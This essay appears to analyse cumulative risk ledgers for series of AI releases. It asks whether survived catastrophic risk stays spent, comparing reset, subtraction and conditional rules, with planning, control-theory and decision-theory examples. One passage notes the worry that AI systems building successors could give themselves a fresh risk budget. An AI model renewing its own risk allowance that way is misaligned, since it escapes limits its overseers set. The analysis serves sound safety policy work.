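# Does Survived Catastrophic Risk Count as Spent in Cumulative AI Risk Accounting?

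## What a cumulative risk ledger is and why survival is a puzzle for it

A cumulative risk ledger is a proposed way to limit the danger from a long series of AI releases. A regulator or the developer first sets an allowance, which is the total probability of catastrophe it will accept over the whole series. Before each release, assessors estimate the chance that the new model will cause a catastrophe, and whoever keeps the ledger subtracts that estimate from the allowance. The amount left is the balance. The developer cannot release a model whose estimated risk exceeds the balance, however small that risk is.

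The catastrophes in question, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI, are irreversible. Nobody could keep a ledger after one, so every past entry a keeper looks back on is a survived risk, meaning a risk the developer took that did not lead to catastrophe.

Suppose a developer's allowance is 1% and each release carries a 0.1% risk, so the allowance covers ten releases by simple subtraction. After five releases without a catastrophe, one could argue that half the allowance is gone. One could also argue that the developer has the full 1% to use again, because the five risks came to nothing and the world is as intact as it was at the start. Which view is right determines whether an eleventh release can ever be allowed and, in the long run, whether the allowance limits anything.

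### What sets a ledger apart from other limits

Most limits on risk don't take past risks into account. Under a per-release test, for example, the regulator judges each model only on its own risk, so if a 0.1% chance of catastrophe is low enough for the first release, it is low enough for the thousandth. But if every release carries that risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.5% over a hundred releases and about 63% over a thousand, even though each release passes the test.

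Existing practice is closer to the per-release test than to a ledger. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers' safety frameworks tend to accept or reject risks one at a time, and that criteria for adding several risks together are often missing or implicit. That gap concerns the risks of a single system, so a developer could close it by adding up all of one model's risks and still start again from zero with the next model.

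The phrase "risk budget" can also mislead, because it sometimes means a cap on present risk. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for tracking an AI system's risk continuously, uses it this way. The total budget B is the sum of separate maximums for datasets, hardware and models, and a system is acceptable while its current risk R satisfies R ≤ B. "Consumed" budget here means current risk, so a developer who swaps a risky dataset for a safer one gets that part of the budget back, and the system's past risk doesn't count against it. Caps on a rate work similarly. The AI Futures Project, for example, suggests at most 1% existential risk per company per month, and each month starts with the same limit.

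### Hazard and cumulative hazard

A ledger's keeper charges each release or period with its hazard, which is the chance that it brings catastrophe, given that none has happened before it. A sixth release happens only in futures where the first five caused no catastrophe, so its hazard of 0.1% applies only in those futures.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how a regulator might pace AI development, sets out the standard conversion from hazards to probabilities. Hazards over time add up to a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. The probability is lower than the sum because each month's hazard matters only if no catastrophe has happened already. The gap widens as H grows. The 75% chance of catastrophe in Gan's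 scenario corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.386, which is above 1 and so cannot be a probability.

For a 1% allowance, adding percentages gives almost the same total as the exact conversion. Ten releases at 0.1% each give a probability of 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or 0.9955%. (In terms of H, each release contributes −ln 0.999, slightly more than 0.001.) An eleventh release would bring the total to 1.09%, so under either method the allowance covers ten releases but not eleven.

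It is less clear what a single charge should cover. Gan separates step hazard, the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties are still unknown, from state hazard, which accrues every month that a model of a given capability is in the world. A ledger with one entry per release has to combine both in one number. State hazard also means that a release is not fully survived the day after launch, since the model is still running and could still do harm. The example of ten releases at 0.1% assumes that each charge covers all the harm a release could ever cause, and that the danger from one release ends before the next begins.

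### The whole series and what remains of it

With that simplification, two probabilities describe the same plan, and they drift apart as the releases go by.

The ex ante probability is the probability of catastrophe over the whole series, judged before the first release. For the ten-release plan it is 0.9955%, and survival does not change it. The remaining probability, which is the chance that a release still to come brings catastrophe, starts at the same figure but falls with each safe release. It is 0.499% after five safe releases and zero after all ten.

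After the fifth release, someone can accept both figures without contradiction. The disagreement is over which of them the 1% should limit. If it limits only the risk still ahead, the developer can now plan ten more releases, for fifteen in all. Judged from the start, a fifteen-release plan has a 1.49% probability of catastrophe, about one and a half times the allowance. After surviving five more releases, the developer could again plan another ten.

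### The "risk contracts" exchange

An early argument over this point took place on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. In September 2016, a user called SquirrelInHell posted *Risk Contracts*, a self-described "crackpot idea" for tradeable permits to risk destroying the world, modeled on the market in carbon dioxide permits. Anyone could run an experiment that might end humanity if they had bought enough risk budget to cover it.

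The sample contract in the post is effectively a risk ledger. Its holder starts with a budget of 5 × 10⁻¹², or five chances in a trillion of destroying the world. For every action, or set of correlated actions, the holder subtracts the probability that it destroys the world, and no rule ever restores any of the budget. The holder promises to do everything possible to keep the budget from falling below zero. Before passing some of it to an independent agent, the holder must also subtract an amount for the chance that the recipient will break the terms. Anyone who builds a new intelligent agent must give it a share of the budget under the same rules.

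One commenter thought this last feature was a mistake, and gave the example of a Friday drive to the cinema with a one-in-ten-million risk of death. On Thursday, the trip seems to use up some of the driver's risk budget. By Saturday the driver is home unharmed, and the commenter says that the risk "turned out to not cost anything" and that "the budget replenishes", so the driver again has a whole life's worth of risk to allocate.

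"Not at all," SquirrelInHell replied. A charge measures "what fraction of the future multiverse (weighted by probability) you spoiled". The picture is of every way the future could unfold from the starting point, each weighted by how likely it is. A release at 0.1% ruins a thousandth of them. The people who come through are living in the other 999 thousandths, and their good fortune does not repair the rest. The commenter was unmoved: once the dangerous moment has passed, the ruined branches drop out of the calculation, and the survivor has 100% of the future left. (The commenter also objected, with an example from Russian roulette, to subtracting probabilities at all. SquirrelInHell called the error negligible when the probabilities are small.)

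The spoiled-futures reply restates the ex ante probability in vivid terms, but it gives a survivor no reason to care about futures that can no longer happen. The comparison with carbon dioxide hides this difficulty. A tonne that a factory emitted last year is still in the air warming the planet, so there is a physical reason to keep counting its permit as used. A survived risk has no such lasting effect once the model behind it can do no more harm, so keeping it on the ledger needs a different justification.

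Elsewhere in the thread, SquirrelInHell came closer to justifying the scheme, writing that its point was to build intelligent systems "so that they do not hand themselves a new budget". The worry was about AI systems that build further AI systems. If each generation got the full budget back after arriving safely, it could run the same risk as its parent, and the total risk over the chain could approach certainty. If the budget only shrinks, the chain can continue forever only if the risks get smaller fast enough. Under a 1% allowance, for example, the first release could carry a 0.5% risk, the second 0.25%, and each later one half the risk of the one before, without ever using up the total.

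The post estimates how much safety work this would take, assuming that one extra unit of work halves the risk of the next system going wrong and that each system passes on a fixed fraction of its own risk budget. Each step then needs a constant amount more work than the step before, so the total grows with the square of the number of steps. That is demanding, though far from impossible. Under a ledger, a developer who wants to keep releasing models must make each one safer than the last, because ten releases at a steady 0.1% risk each would use up the budget.

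SquirrelInHell also argued that if many people, acting separately, each found it reasonable to accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the world for a huge personal gain, their sensible choices would add up to disaster. This supports some shared limit on risk, but it does not by itself show that survived risks should still count against that limit.

The commenter also doubted that anyone could measure such tiny probabilities of world destruction. SquirrelInHell answered that upper bounds were enough, as when an engineer calculates how many error-checking modules a system needs to stay within its limit. Other participants doubted that anyone could find trustworthy bounds for dangers that nobody has thought of, and one cited Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed despite carefully calculating its risk. This objection counts against any numerical limit, including a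 per-release test.

The commenter's question about where the budget comes from bears more directly on survival. SquirrelInHell answered that each human alive in 2016 might receive 10⁻¹⁵, and that the overall level was a choice. The commenter presumed that any sensible figure would come from weighing costs against benefits. But if the budget is set that way, a developer who has survived ten releases can weigh costs and benefits again for the eleventh, and will find the same 0.1% hazard as for the first.

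### What to do next and what policy to have

The two sides of the LessWrong exchange were answering different questions. The commenter asked what to do next, given that the world is still here. SquirrelInHell asked what policy to have for a whole population of people and machines before anyone knows how the risks will turn out. Survival is decisive information for the first question, but it has not yet happened when the policy in the second is chosen.

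The same split appeared during the COVID-19 pandemic, when some households kept risk ledgers in microCOVIDs, each a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease. The *Q&A* in the microCOVID white paper offered healthy people a standard budget of 1% a year, or 10,000 microCOVIDs, which is 192 a week. The stakes were lower than in the AI case, most people who caught the disease recovered, and the budget reset each week. Within any one week, though, households still had to decide whether risk they had taken without catching the disease counted as spent.

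In the LessWrong post *Mildly against COVID risk budgets*, the narrator has a budget of 200 microCOVIDs a week, used about 150 at a coffee shop in the morning, and now wants to go to a party that would add another 200. Taken alone, the party is well worth its risk. The coffee shop visit seems irrelevant, because the party will be just as enjoyable either way and the narrator is very unlikely to have become infectious since the morning. *Risk Budgets vs. Basic Decision Theory*, another post on the forum, expresses this reasoning as a formula. If an activity brings a benefit U and has a probability p of causing a loss C, its expected value is E = U − pC. The formula has no term for past risk, so if E is positive, the activity is worth doing as many times as one likes, and a cap has no role. The post finds this argument hard to fault but still calls risk budgets "very sensible", and the puzzle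 is how to reconcile the two.

In a reply to *Mildly against COVID risk budgets*, a user called gjm argued that the narrator should be choosing a policy. Someone who goes to this party, and is consistent, will go to every party like it, so the narrator should ask how often such parties come up and whether the resulting rate of risk is acceptable. This makes the coffee shop relevant again, as one instance of a habit whose total risk the narrator may or may not want to run. But gjm's argument does not show that the right policy is a fixed weekly cap. A person could consider the yearly total, decide that the parties are worth it, and reasonably drop the budget.

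An AI developer faces both questions. Before the first release, it asks what policy to have, and may decide to stop after ten releases. After ten safe releases, it has a new model ready with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and asks what to do next. If it lets the second question override the first whenever a new model is ready, its actual policy was always to release any model that seemed worth the risk at the time. At 0.1% per release, that policy carries a 63% chance of catastrophe by the thousandth release.

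## How the remaining allowance changes after a survived release

There are three plausible rules for calculating the remaining allowance after the fifth safe release in the ten-release example.

### Three rules

R is the allowance, and R_k is the probability, assessed before the first release, of a catastrophe in the first k releases. If those releases have hazards h₁, h₂, …, h_k, then R_k = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_k). For five releases with a hazard of 0.1% each, R₅ is 0.499%.

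Under the reset rule, the balance returns to R after each safe release, however much risk the developer has survived. The full 1% is therefore available for the sixth release.

Under the subtraction rule, the keeper permanently subtracts each hazard from the allowance. Five charges of 0.1% reduce a 1% allowance to 0.500%. The sample contract in *Risk Contracts* follows this rule and includes the instruction to use "simple subtraction unless correlation between actions is very high".

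The conditional rule starts from a requirement: the ex ante probability of catastrophe over the whole series, past and future releases together, must stay within R. Suppose the developer has survived k releases and is planning more, with a probability B that one of the new ones brings catastrophe. Judged from the start, the series can go wrong in two ways. Either catastrophe comes in the first k releases, which has probability R_k, or the world gets through those, with probability 1 − R_k, and catastrophe comes later, with probability B. The total is

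R_k + (1 − R_k)B.

Requiring this to be no more than R gives

B ≤ (R − R_k)/(1 − R_k).

The right-hand side is the conditional balance. In the example it is (0.01 − 0.00499)/(1 − 0.00499), or about 0.504%. The keeper can also update the balance one release at a time. After a survived release with hazard h, a balance B becomes (B − h)/(1 − h), and applying this formula five times also gives 0.504%.

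When risks are this small, the subtraction rule and the conditional rule leave nearly the same allowance. After ten releases, the subtraction rule leaves nothing and the conditional rule leaves 0.0045%, which is far too little for an eleventh release.

The choice of rule matters more when the allowance and hazard are large, as in Gan's scenario. Suppose the allowance is 40% and the developer has survived one release with a 20% hazard. The remaining allowance is 40% under the reset rule, 20% under subtraction, and (0.40 − 0.20)/0.80 = 25% under the conditional rule. The table also gives the ex ante probability of catastrophe across both releases if the developer uses all of the remaining allowance on one more release.

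| Rule | Balance, 1% allowance, five releases survived | Whole series | Balance, 40% allowance, 20% survived | Whole series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | 1% | 1.49% | 40% | 52% |
| Subtraction | 0.500% | 0.997% | 20% | 36% |
| Conditional | 0.504% | 1% | 25% | 40% |

Subtraction never breaks the limit, because the chance that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances (Boole's inequality). But it leaves some of the allowance unused. If a developer spread a 40% allowance over many releases with tiny risks, the subtraction rule would stop the series when the true probability of at least one catastrophe was only about 33%.

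The reset rule lets cumulative risk exceed the limit and keep growing. If a developer uses a new 1% allowance every year, its chance of causing a catastrophe within 50 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Under the conditional rule, the chance would still be 1%.

### Why survival gives a little back

A survived risk still counts against the allowance, but the conditional balance is larger than the subtraction balance because it is a share of only the futures that are still intact. Suppose there are 100,000 equally likely futures at the start of the series. A 1% allowance lets 1,000 of them end in catastrophe. The first five releases ruin 499, which leaves room for 501 more. Surviving those releases doesn't increase the 501, but the developer is now in one of the 99,501 intact futures, and 501 is 0.504% of 99,501.

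With a full refund, the developer could ruin 1% of the 99,501 surviving futures, or 995. Adding the 499 already ruined gives 1,494 of the original 100,000, or the 1.49% in the table.

Surviving a release restores R_k × B of the allowance, where R_k is the risk survived and B is the new balance. For the 40% allowance, this is 20% of 25%, or five percentage points. For the 1% allowance, it is 0.0025 points. The rest of the gap between 0.500% and 0.504% arises because simple addition puts the past risk at 0.5% instead of 0.499%. The amount restored is always smaller than the amount deducted, so any release that carries some risk lowers the balance.

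When risk is measured as cumulative hazard, surviving a release restores none of the allowance it used. The conditional rule subtracts the release's hazard from the allowance. The small gain from survival appears only when the account keeper converts the remaining allowance back into a percentage.

### Seven pulls of the trigger

Subtracting percentages also makes the total charge depend on how the keeper divides the same danger into events. The commenter in the *Risk Contracts* thread complained that this makes the scheme "vulnerable to redefinitions" and illustrated the problem with Russian roulette. A player has a six-chamber revolver with one bullet and spins the cylinder before every pull, so each pull has a 1/6 chance of killing the player. If the keeper enters seven pulls separately, the charges add up to 7/6, which is more than 100%. If the keeper enters all seven as a single event,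 the charge is 1 − (5/6)⁷, or about 72%, because the player has about a 28% chance of surviving them all.

A player with an allowance of 75% could fit in more pulls by entering them as one event. Four pulls entered separately use up 67%, and a fifth would go over the limit, but seven pulls fit if they are entered together. An AI developer under a subtraction rule would likewise do better to present a year's models as one large release.

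The reset rule has the opposite weakness. With an allowance of 20%, the keeper would refuse seven pulls as a package, because their combined risk is 72%, but would approve each one separately, because its risk is only 17%. A developer could get almost any amount of risk past a reset rule by splitting it across releases that each fit within the allowance.

Under the conditional rule, the remaining balance is the same whether the player takes the risk in several pulls or all at once. Starting from 75%, the balance after each safe pull is 70%, 64%, 56.8%, 48.2%, 37.8%, 25.4% and 10.4%, so the player can take only seven pulls. A single event with the same total risk, a 72.09% chance of death, leaves (0.7500 − 0.7209)/(1 − 0.7209), which is also 10.4%.

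For any series of survived releases, updating the allowance after each one gives the same result as updating it once for the whole series. Replacing B with (B − h)/(1 − h) divides 1 − B by 1 − h, the chance of surviving the release. The chance of surviving the whole series is the product of the separate chances, and dividing by each chance in turn is the same as dividing once by their product.

The pulls don't have to be independent either, provided each charge is a true hazard. Suppose the player doesn't spin the cylinder again after the first pull. Only five chambers remain, so the second pull has a hazard of 1/5. The chance of surviving both pulls is 5/6 × 4/5 = 2/3, whether the keeper records them as one entry or two. When charges are true hazards, the exception for highly correlated actions in *Risk Contracts* is therefore unnecessary.

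The commenter was right that the scheme should multiply probabilities rather than subtract them, but multiplying doesn't support the commenter's view that the budget replenishes after a safe trip. Multiplying the probabilities and holding the whole series to the original limit gives the conditional rule, under which the balance only falls.

### Planners that start afresh

The same choice arises in the design of self-driving vehicles. A vehicle typically plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step, checks its position, and plans again, many times a minute. To limit the chance of a crash over a whole journey, the designer needs a rule for how much risk each new plan may contain.

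*Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses a racetrack example to show how total risk can exceed the original limit if that limit is reapplied partway through. A driver wants to take two sharp curves as fast as possible with at most a 10% chance of crashing. The risk is 10% at 100 mph on the first curve and 10% at 90 mph on the second, while either curve is safe at 70 mph. The best plan at the start is to take the first curve at 100 mph and the second at 70 mph, which uses the full 10%. But if the driver survives the first curve and plans again with a fresh 10%, the best speed for the second becomes 90 mph. The total chance of a crash, counted from the start, is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%. Under either the subtraction rule or the conditional rule, the remaining allowance after the first curve would be zero, and the driver would slow down as planned.

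Every plan in this example stays within the 10% limit, but the software schedules the safe half of the plan for later and then discards it. Huang and colleagues show that a planner looking N steps ahead can, at worst, use the allowance for all N steps on the first step every time, and so take up to N times the intended risk.

Ayton and Williams (2018) use "execution risk" to mean the chance of failure still ahead, given the history so far. *Vulcan*, their planning algorithm for missions such as underwater exploration, limits execution risk at the starting point, where it equals the ex ante probability of failure. A reset rule applies the same limit again at every later date, each time to a new plan.

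The planner that Huang and colleagues propose subtracts the estimated risk of each action from a running budget, and makes an emergency stop if it cannot find a plan that fits within what remains. In 1,000 simulated trials of a junction with an oncoming vehicle and a 1% risk limit, it collided in 1.0% of them. A planner that renewed its limit at every step collided in only 0.1%, because its predictions were overcautious and the junction held just one risky event. The case against resetting therefore rests on the racetrack arithmetic, which requires at least two separate risks. A series of AI releases meets that condition because each release adds another risk.

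Their planner can also add a fixed top-up, δ, to the budget at every step. With a starting budget of ρ₀, it guarantees a total risk of at most ρ₀ + δT after T steps. On a real truck driving among simulated obstacles, the team used a starting budget of one in 100,000 and a top-up of one in a million per step, and the truck stayed within the budget. A top-up is more transparent than a reset because the designer states in advance how fast the total may grow. But it limits only the rate, so over a long enough period it permits any amount of risk.

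### Safety over a whole mission

The conditional rule has a close relative in control engineering, the study of how to steer machines and other systems that random disturbances push about. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, consider a mission of N steps. At each step k the system is in some state s_k, such as a vehicle's position and speed, and a policy π sets the controls according to the state. The "mission-wide" constraint is

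P(s₁, …, s_N all safe | s₀, π) ≥ S,

where S is the required probability that the system stays safe from beginning to end. In the language of a ledger, S is 1 − R.

The alternative is to limit the risk at each step separately. To guarantee using Boole's inequality that a mission of N steps is safe with probability S, each step must be safe with probability at least (N − 1)/N + S/N. If S is 99%, each step must be 99.9% safe over ten steps, but 99.999% safe over a thousand. Wang and Gros object that such limits ignore how failures at different steps are correlated. A vehicle that is too close to a wall at one moment is probably still too close at the next, so adding up the risks of the steps counts the same danger twice.

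Once the mission is under way, the engineers also care about the probability that the rest of it will be safe, P(s_{k+1}, …, s_N all safe | s_k, π). Meeting the mission-wide constraint at the start does not guarantee that this probability stays above S. A gust of wind might push a drone towards a building, and its chance of finishing safely from there could be well below S even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

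Wang and Gros prove that, under a fixed policy, the remaining probability of safety stays the same on average. This average covers every way the mission could have gone up to step k, counting missions that have already failed as zero. With ten releases at 0.1% risk each, the chance of getting through all ten is 99.0045% at the start. After five releases, 99.501% of futures have survived, and in those the chance of getting through the rest is 99.501%. In the others it is zero. The average is 0.99501 × 0.99501 + 0.00499 × 0, which is again 99.0045%.

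The commenter on LessWrong was right that the survivors' outlook improves, but the improvement exactly balances the loss in the futures that ended in catastrophe. If the survivors treat their better outlook as room for ten more releases, the average chance of survival across all futures drops to 98.51%.

Wang and Gros suggest reading the result as a frequency, meaning that over many missions under the same policy, the share that succeed will approach a value of at least S. A drone operator could observe this, but a series of AI releases happens only once, so the average describes only the prospects as they looked before the first release.

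Real controllers revise their plans, and the paper gives a condition for doing so safely. Each new plan must keep at least a fraction γ of the remaining safety that the old plan would have had from the current state. This is always possible, since the controller can keep the old plan. If γ is 1, the new plan must be at least as safe as the old one, and the condition agrees with the conditional rule. If a plan's total risk at the outset was the whole allowance R, its remaining risk after k safe releases is exactly (R − R_k)/(1 − R_k), so the conditional balance equals the risk that the original plan still carried at that point.

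If γ is even slightly below 1, the losses compound. Wang and Gros simulated a simple system over 11 steps, with an initial plan at least 98% safe and γ = 0.99 at each of the ten revisions. The safety guarantee for the whole mission is 0.98 × 0.99¹⁰, or 88.63%. Losing 1% of the remaining safety at each revision raises the permitted risk from 2% to more than 11%. A ledger keeper who allowed a small extra margin at every review would have the same problem.

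The system stayed safe in 99.88% of 100,000 simulated missions, far more often than guaranteed. It did so well because the controller drew a large sample of possible disturbances and chose controls that kept the system safe under all of them, which is a very cautious way to meet a probability limit. The guarantee held in the simulation, but we can learn little from it about a mission that used its full allowance.

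### What a planner has to remember

A later group of papers covers how to find the best policy under a mission-wide limit, and also shows how much of the past a planner needs to know. The usual method is dynamic programming, which finds the best final choice for every possible situation, then the best choice before that, and so on back to the start. It works only if the description of the current situation contains everything that matters.

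*Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (Wang and Gros, 2022) shows that the current state is enough to choose the next action if the penalty for risk is affine, meaning that each percentage point of lost safety adds the same penalty. With a hard limit, the penalty is zero up to the limit and infinite beyond it, and ordinary dynamic programming fails. A ledger treats two developers with identical models and hazards differently if one has used 0.9 percentage points of a 1% allowance and the other has used 0.1.

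The paper adds the missing information to the state. Along with the system's present condition, the planner tracks the probability of having reached each possible condition without failing. These probabilities sum to the chance of having stayed safe so far, 1 − R_k. The method is exact and is in effect a very detailed ledger, but it is so hard to compute that the paper's only example has two steps.

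Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, found that the planner can manage with much less. It needs one yes-or-no entry, recording whether the path has been safe so far, and a price λ that it puts on finishing safely. For any given price, ordinary dynamic programming finds the policy with the best trade-off between cost and safety. The designer tries different prices until reaching the lowest one that meets the mission-wide limit. (The best policy is sometimes a random choice between two, made before the mission starts.)

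If failure ends a costly mission early, the planner in this method may invite failure to reduce its total cost, up to the permitted probability. For catastrophic and irreversible failures, *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by counting only the costs of paths that stay safe, since savings such as the battery charge left in a crashed drone are useless. In the paper's simulation of a delivery robot that must succeed 60% of the time, successful trips cost 21.8 on average under the standard policy, which sometimes gave up on the delivery, and 19.7 under the new policy. The planner must now also track the costs it has accumulated, but it still doesn't need a running total of risk.

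Every survivor has the same entry, "safe so far", so a planner can respect a limit on the whole series without tracking how much risk it has survived. The planner doesn't need a ledger because the designer sets the price λ once, at the start, at the level that keeps the entire series within the limit. Suppose a developer recalculated λ after five safe releases, requiring only that the remaining releases stay within a full 1%. The new price would be no higher than the original, and usually lower, and the developer would accept risks that the original price ruled out, just as under the reset rule. To stay within the allowance, a developer has to keep either the record of past risk or the original price. The arithmetic cannot establish whether a survivor has good reason to keep either.

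## The argument that survived risk is sunk

On the forward-looking view, only the future consequences of a choice matter when deciding whether to make it. A developer who has survived ten releases should therefore judge the eleventh by its hazard, its benefit and what the world could lose, and ignore the risk of the first ten.

### Survived risk as a sunk cost

Business and economics textbooks teach that unrecoverable costs should not influence a present decision. Doody (2020), in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, gives the example of someone who buys a $100 opera ticket and, on the night, would rather stay at home. If they had found the ticket in the street, they would stay at home. The textbook advice is to do the same with the ticket they bought, since the $100 is gone either way. Doody defines honoring sunk costs as choosing one option when, with everything else the same, one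 would have chosen the other had one not sunk the costs.

The keeper of a risk ledger fits this definition because they refuse an eleventh release that they would have allowed as the first, with the same hazard and benefit. Like the opera-goer, they let the past change their decision even though it doesn't change what lies ahead, except that the opera-goer carries on and the keeper stops. The keeper's position even looks weaker, because the opera-goer lost $100, while someone who survived ten safe releases lost nothing.

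Doody argues, against the textbooks, that honoring sunk costs can be reasonable because people care about being able to tell a plausible story in which their past choices did not turn out badly. Going to the opera, for example, hides that buying the ticket was a mistake. This defense gives the keeper little support, since ten safe releases turned out well and there is no bad outcome to hide.

However, calling survived risk a sunk cost doesn't prove that it is irrelevant. Doody notes that honoring sunk costs appears to violate the Separability Axiom, which requires a person at any point in a decision tree to choose as they would if the tree began there. The axiom's main support comes from expected utility theory.

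### Why lost futures drop out of the comparison

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. For each act, the chooser multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results to get the act's expected utility. The chooser then picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* summarizes the theory.

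One of the theory's standard axioms is Independence. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson 2020) states it as the requirement that if someone prefers X to Y, they should also prefer a lottery between X and Z to a lottery between Y and Z, provided Z has the same probability in both. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two trips a traveler gets, and someone offers the traveler extra spending money if the first trip comes up. The traveler should take the offer, whatever the second trip is like, because the offer doesn't affect it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls the underlying assumption separability, meaning that what an outcome contributes to an option's value doesn't depend on what else might have happened.

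Before the first release, a developer could plan to stop after ten releases or to continue to an eleventh. Both plans carry a 0.9955% chance of catastrophe during the first ten releases, and in those futures their results are identical because there is no eleventh release. By Independence, the choice between the plans depends only on the other 99.0045% of futures, where the first ten releases went safely. If the eleventh release is worth its risk after ten safe ones, the longer plan is better from the start. So for someone who maximizes expected utility, choosing a policy at the start and choosing what to do next lead to the same decision, as long as their aims and information stay the same.

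A hard limit on total risk violates Independence. Let X be releasing the eleventh model, Y holding it back, and Z a catastrophe. With the full 1% allowance available, a keeper who wants the model's benefits prefers X to Y. If both options carry an added 0.9955% chance of Z, X brings the total risk to 1.09%, which is over the limit, so the keeper prefers Y. This reversal violates even a weak version of Independence, which Gustafsson defends from very minimal assumptions.

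Gustafsson explains that the usual defense of Independence is to show that anyone who violates it would be forced, in some sequence of choices, to act against their own preferences. A keeper can face such a sequence. Suppose that before the first release, someone offers to destroy the design of the eleventh model for a small fee. The keeper prefers the ten-release plan, but expects that after ten safe releases they will look at the eleventh model afresh and want to release it, so they pay the fee. In every future, they are then worse off by the fee than if they had declined the offer and later held the model back.

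The keeper could save the fee by sticking to the original plan after surviving, but this means giving up the Separability Axiom. Some theories of rational choice reject separability, so their supporters can reject the argument at this step.

### The release test

With separability in place, the forward-looking view gives a simple test for any release. Let W be the value of the future if the developer holds the model back, b the extra benefit of releasing it safely, and h its hazard. A catastrophe has a value of zero. Holding the model back is worth W, and releasing it is worth (1 − h)(W + b), so the developer should release when

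(1 − h)(W + b) > W, or equivalently b > hW/(1 − h).

The formula includes no past hazards. If the developer had judged the eleventh release before the series began, it would have multiplied both sides of the first inequality by the chance of surviving the first ten releases, and that factor would have canceled.

Suppose W is 1,000 and h is 0.1%. The benefit must then exceed 0.001 × 1,000/0.999, or about 1.001. If the world has used up the benefits of the earlier releases by the eleventh, W is again 1,000 and the required benefit is the same.

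The conditional rule gives a different result. Suppose the first model has a benefit of 1.1, so releasing it raises expected value by about 0.1, from 1,000 to 1,000.1. The keeper allows it because the full 1% is available. After ten releases, the balance is about 0.0045%, and the next model has the same 0.1% hazard but a benefit of 5. Releasing it would raise expected value by about 4, roughly 40 times the gain from the first model, but the keeper must refuse.

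No single value of W, the value of the future, justifies both decisions. Allowing the first release makes sense only if W is less than about 1,099, and refusing the eleventh makes sense only if W is more than 4,995. On the forward-looking view, the keeper is acting as if survival had become more than four times as valuable, though only the number of past releases has changed.

A defender of the ledger could reply that a good planner would have saved the allowance for better models. That would improve the selection of models, but a limit of ten would still exclude an eleventh model worth 5, even if the other ten were just as good. Excluding it lowers the expected value, as judged before the first release, by about 3.96, the gain of 4 multiplied by the 99% chance of reaching that release.

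### What can carry forward from the past

On the forward-looking view, the past matters to a decision only through its effects on h, b and W. Two developers with the same h, b and W should therefore be treated alike, however much risk each has survived.

Knowledge is one thing that carries forward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that under conditionalization, the standard rule for learning, someone who becomes certain of a fact should adopt the degrees of belief they previously held conditional on that fact. A developer who learned from earlier releases how its models fail should therefore revise its estimate of h. In Gan's model, safety research builds a stock of knowledge that lowers every later hazard, and a month of research at the usual share of computing power reduces the hazard by 8.3%. At that rate, a year of research would cut a 0.1% hazard to about 0.036%, and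 the benefit needed to justify a release would fall from about 1.001 to 0.356. Gan fitted the 8.3% to the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured the real figure. The reduction comes from the research, so a developer that learned the same things without risking a catastrophe would get the same reduction.

Past releases also change the conditions for the next one. Earlier models may still be running, and they could make a new model more dangerous by working with it, or less dangerous by helping people monitor it. Competitors may have released similar models, which would reduce the added benefit of releasing another. The developer has to include these effects in its estimates, but that would be true even if the earlier releases had carried no risk.

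The value of survival can change too. Suppose each release permanently adds 1.1 to a future that starts at 1,000. The required benefit rises as the future becomes more valuable. After ninety releases, W is 1,099 and the required benefit is just over 1.1, so the developer should stop. The test ends the series without using any record of past risk, but only after the cumulative risk has reached about 8.6%, far above a 1% allowance.

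The same reasoning applies to the series of a thousand releases with a 63% total chance of catastrophe. If the benefits last, the forward-looking view can accept every release only if the future at the end is worth at least 2,720, or 2.72 times its value at the start.

Future danger lowers the value of survival. In the model of *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), society's discount rate, the rate at which future welfare loses weight, is the individual death rate plus the extinction hazard minus the birth rate. For example, a steady yearly benefit discounted at 1% a year is worth about 100 times the yearly amount. Adding an extinction hazard of 1% a year raises the discount rate to 2%, which roughly halves both that value and the benefit needed to justify a release. A developer who expects others to keep endangering the world therefore has a reason to accept more risk. If the dangerous period ends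 safely, the value of survival rises again and a release needs a larger benefit to justify it, so survivors may have reason to be more careful than before.

### Economic estimates of acceptable risk

Economists who study how much AI risk to accept generally reason in this forward-looking way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of two players racing to build artificial general intelligence, includes a benevolent planner who deploys the technology only if its value exceeds

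V* = [I + 2(1 − π)D]/π,

where I is the cost of deploying, π the probability that deployment is safe, and D the loss each player suffers in a catastrophe. If deployment costs nothing, this is the release test, with 1 − π as the hazard and the two players' combined loss, 2D, as W.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that society will develop advanced AI and asks how much it should spend on making it safer. The model has a single extinction risk at the end of a roughly ten-year period, and safety spending during that period lowers it. At the optimal level of spending, the ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of three factors: how effectively spending reduces the risk, how large the remaining risk is, and how much people value the rest of their lives. With cautious values, the ratio is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

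The full calculation gives much higher figures. In Jones's baseline, the risk is 1% without any spending, money can eliminate at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, even with no weight on future generations. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, in which the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in about a third of them, mainly because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

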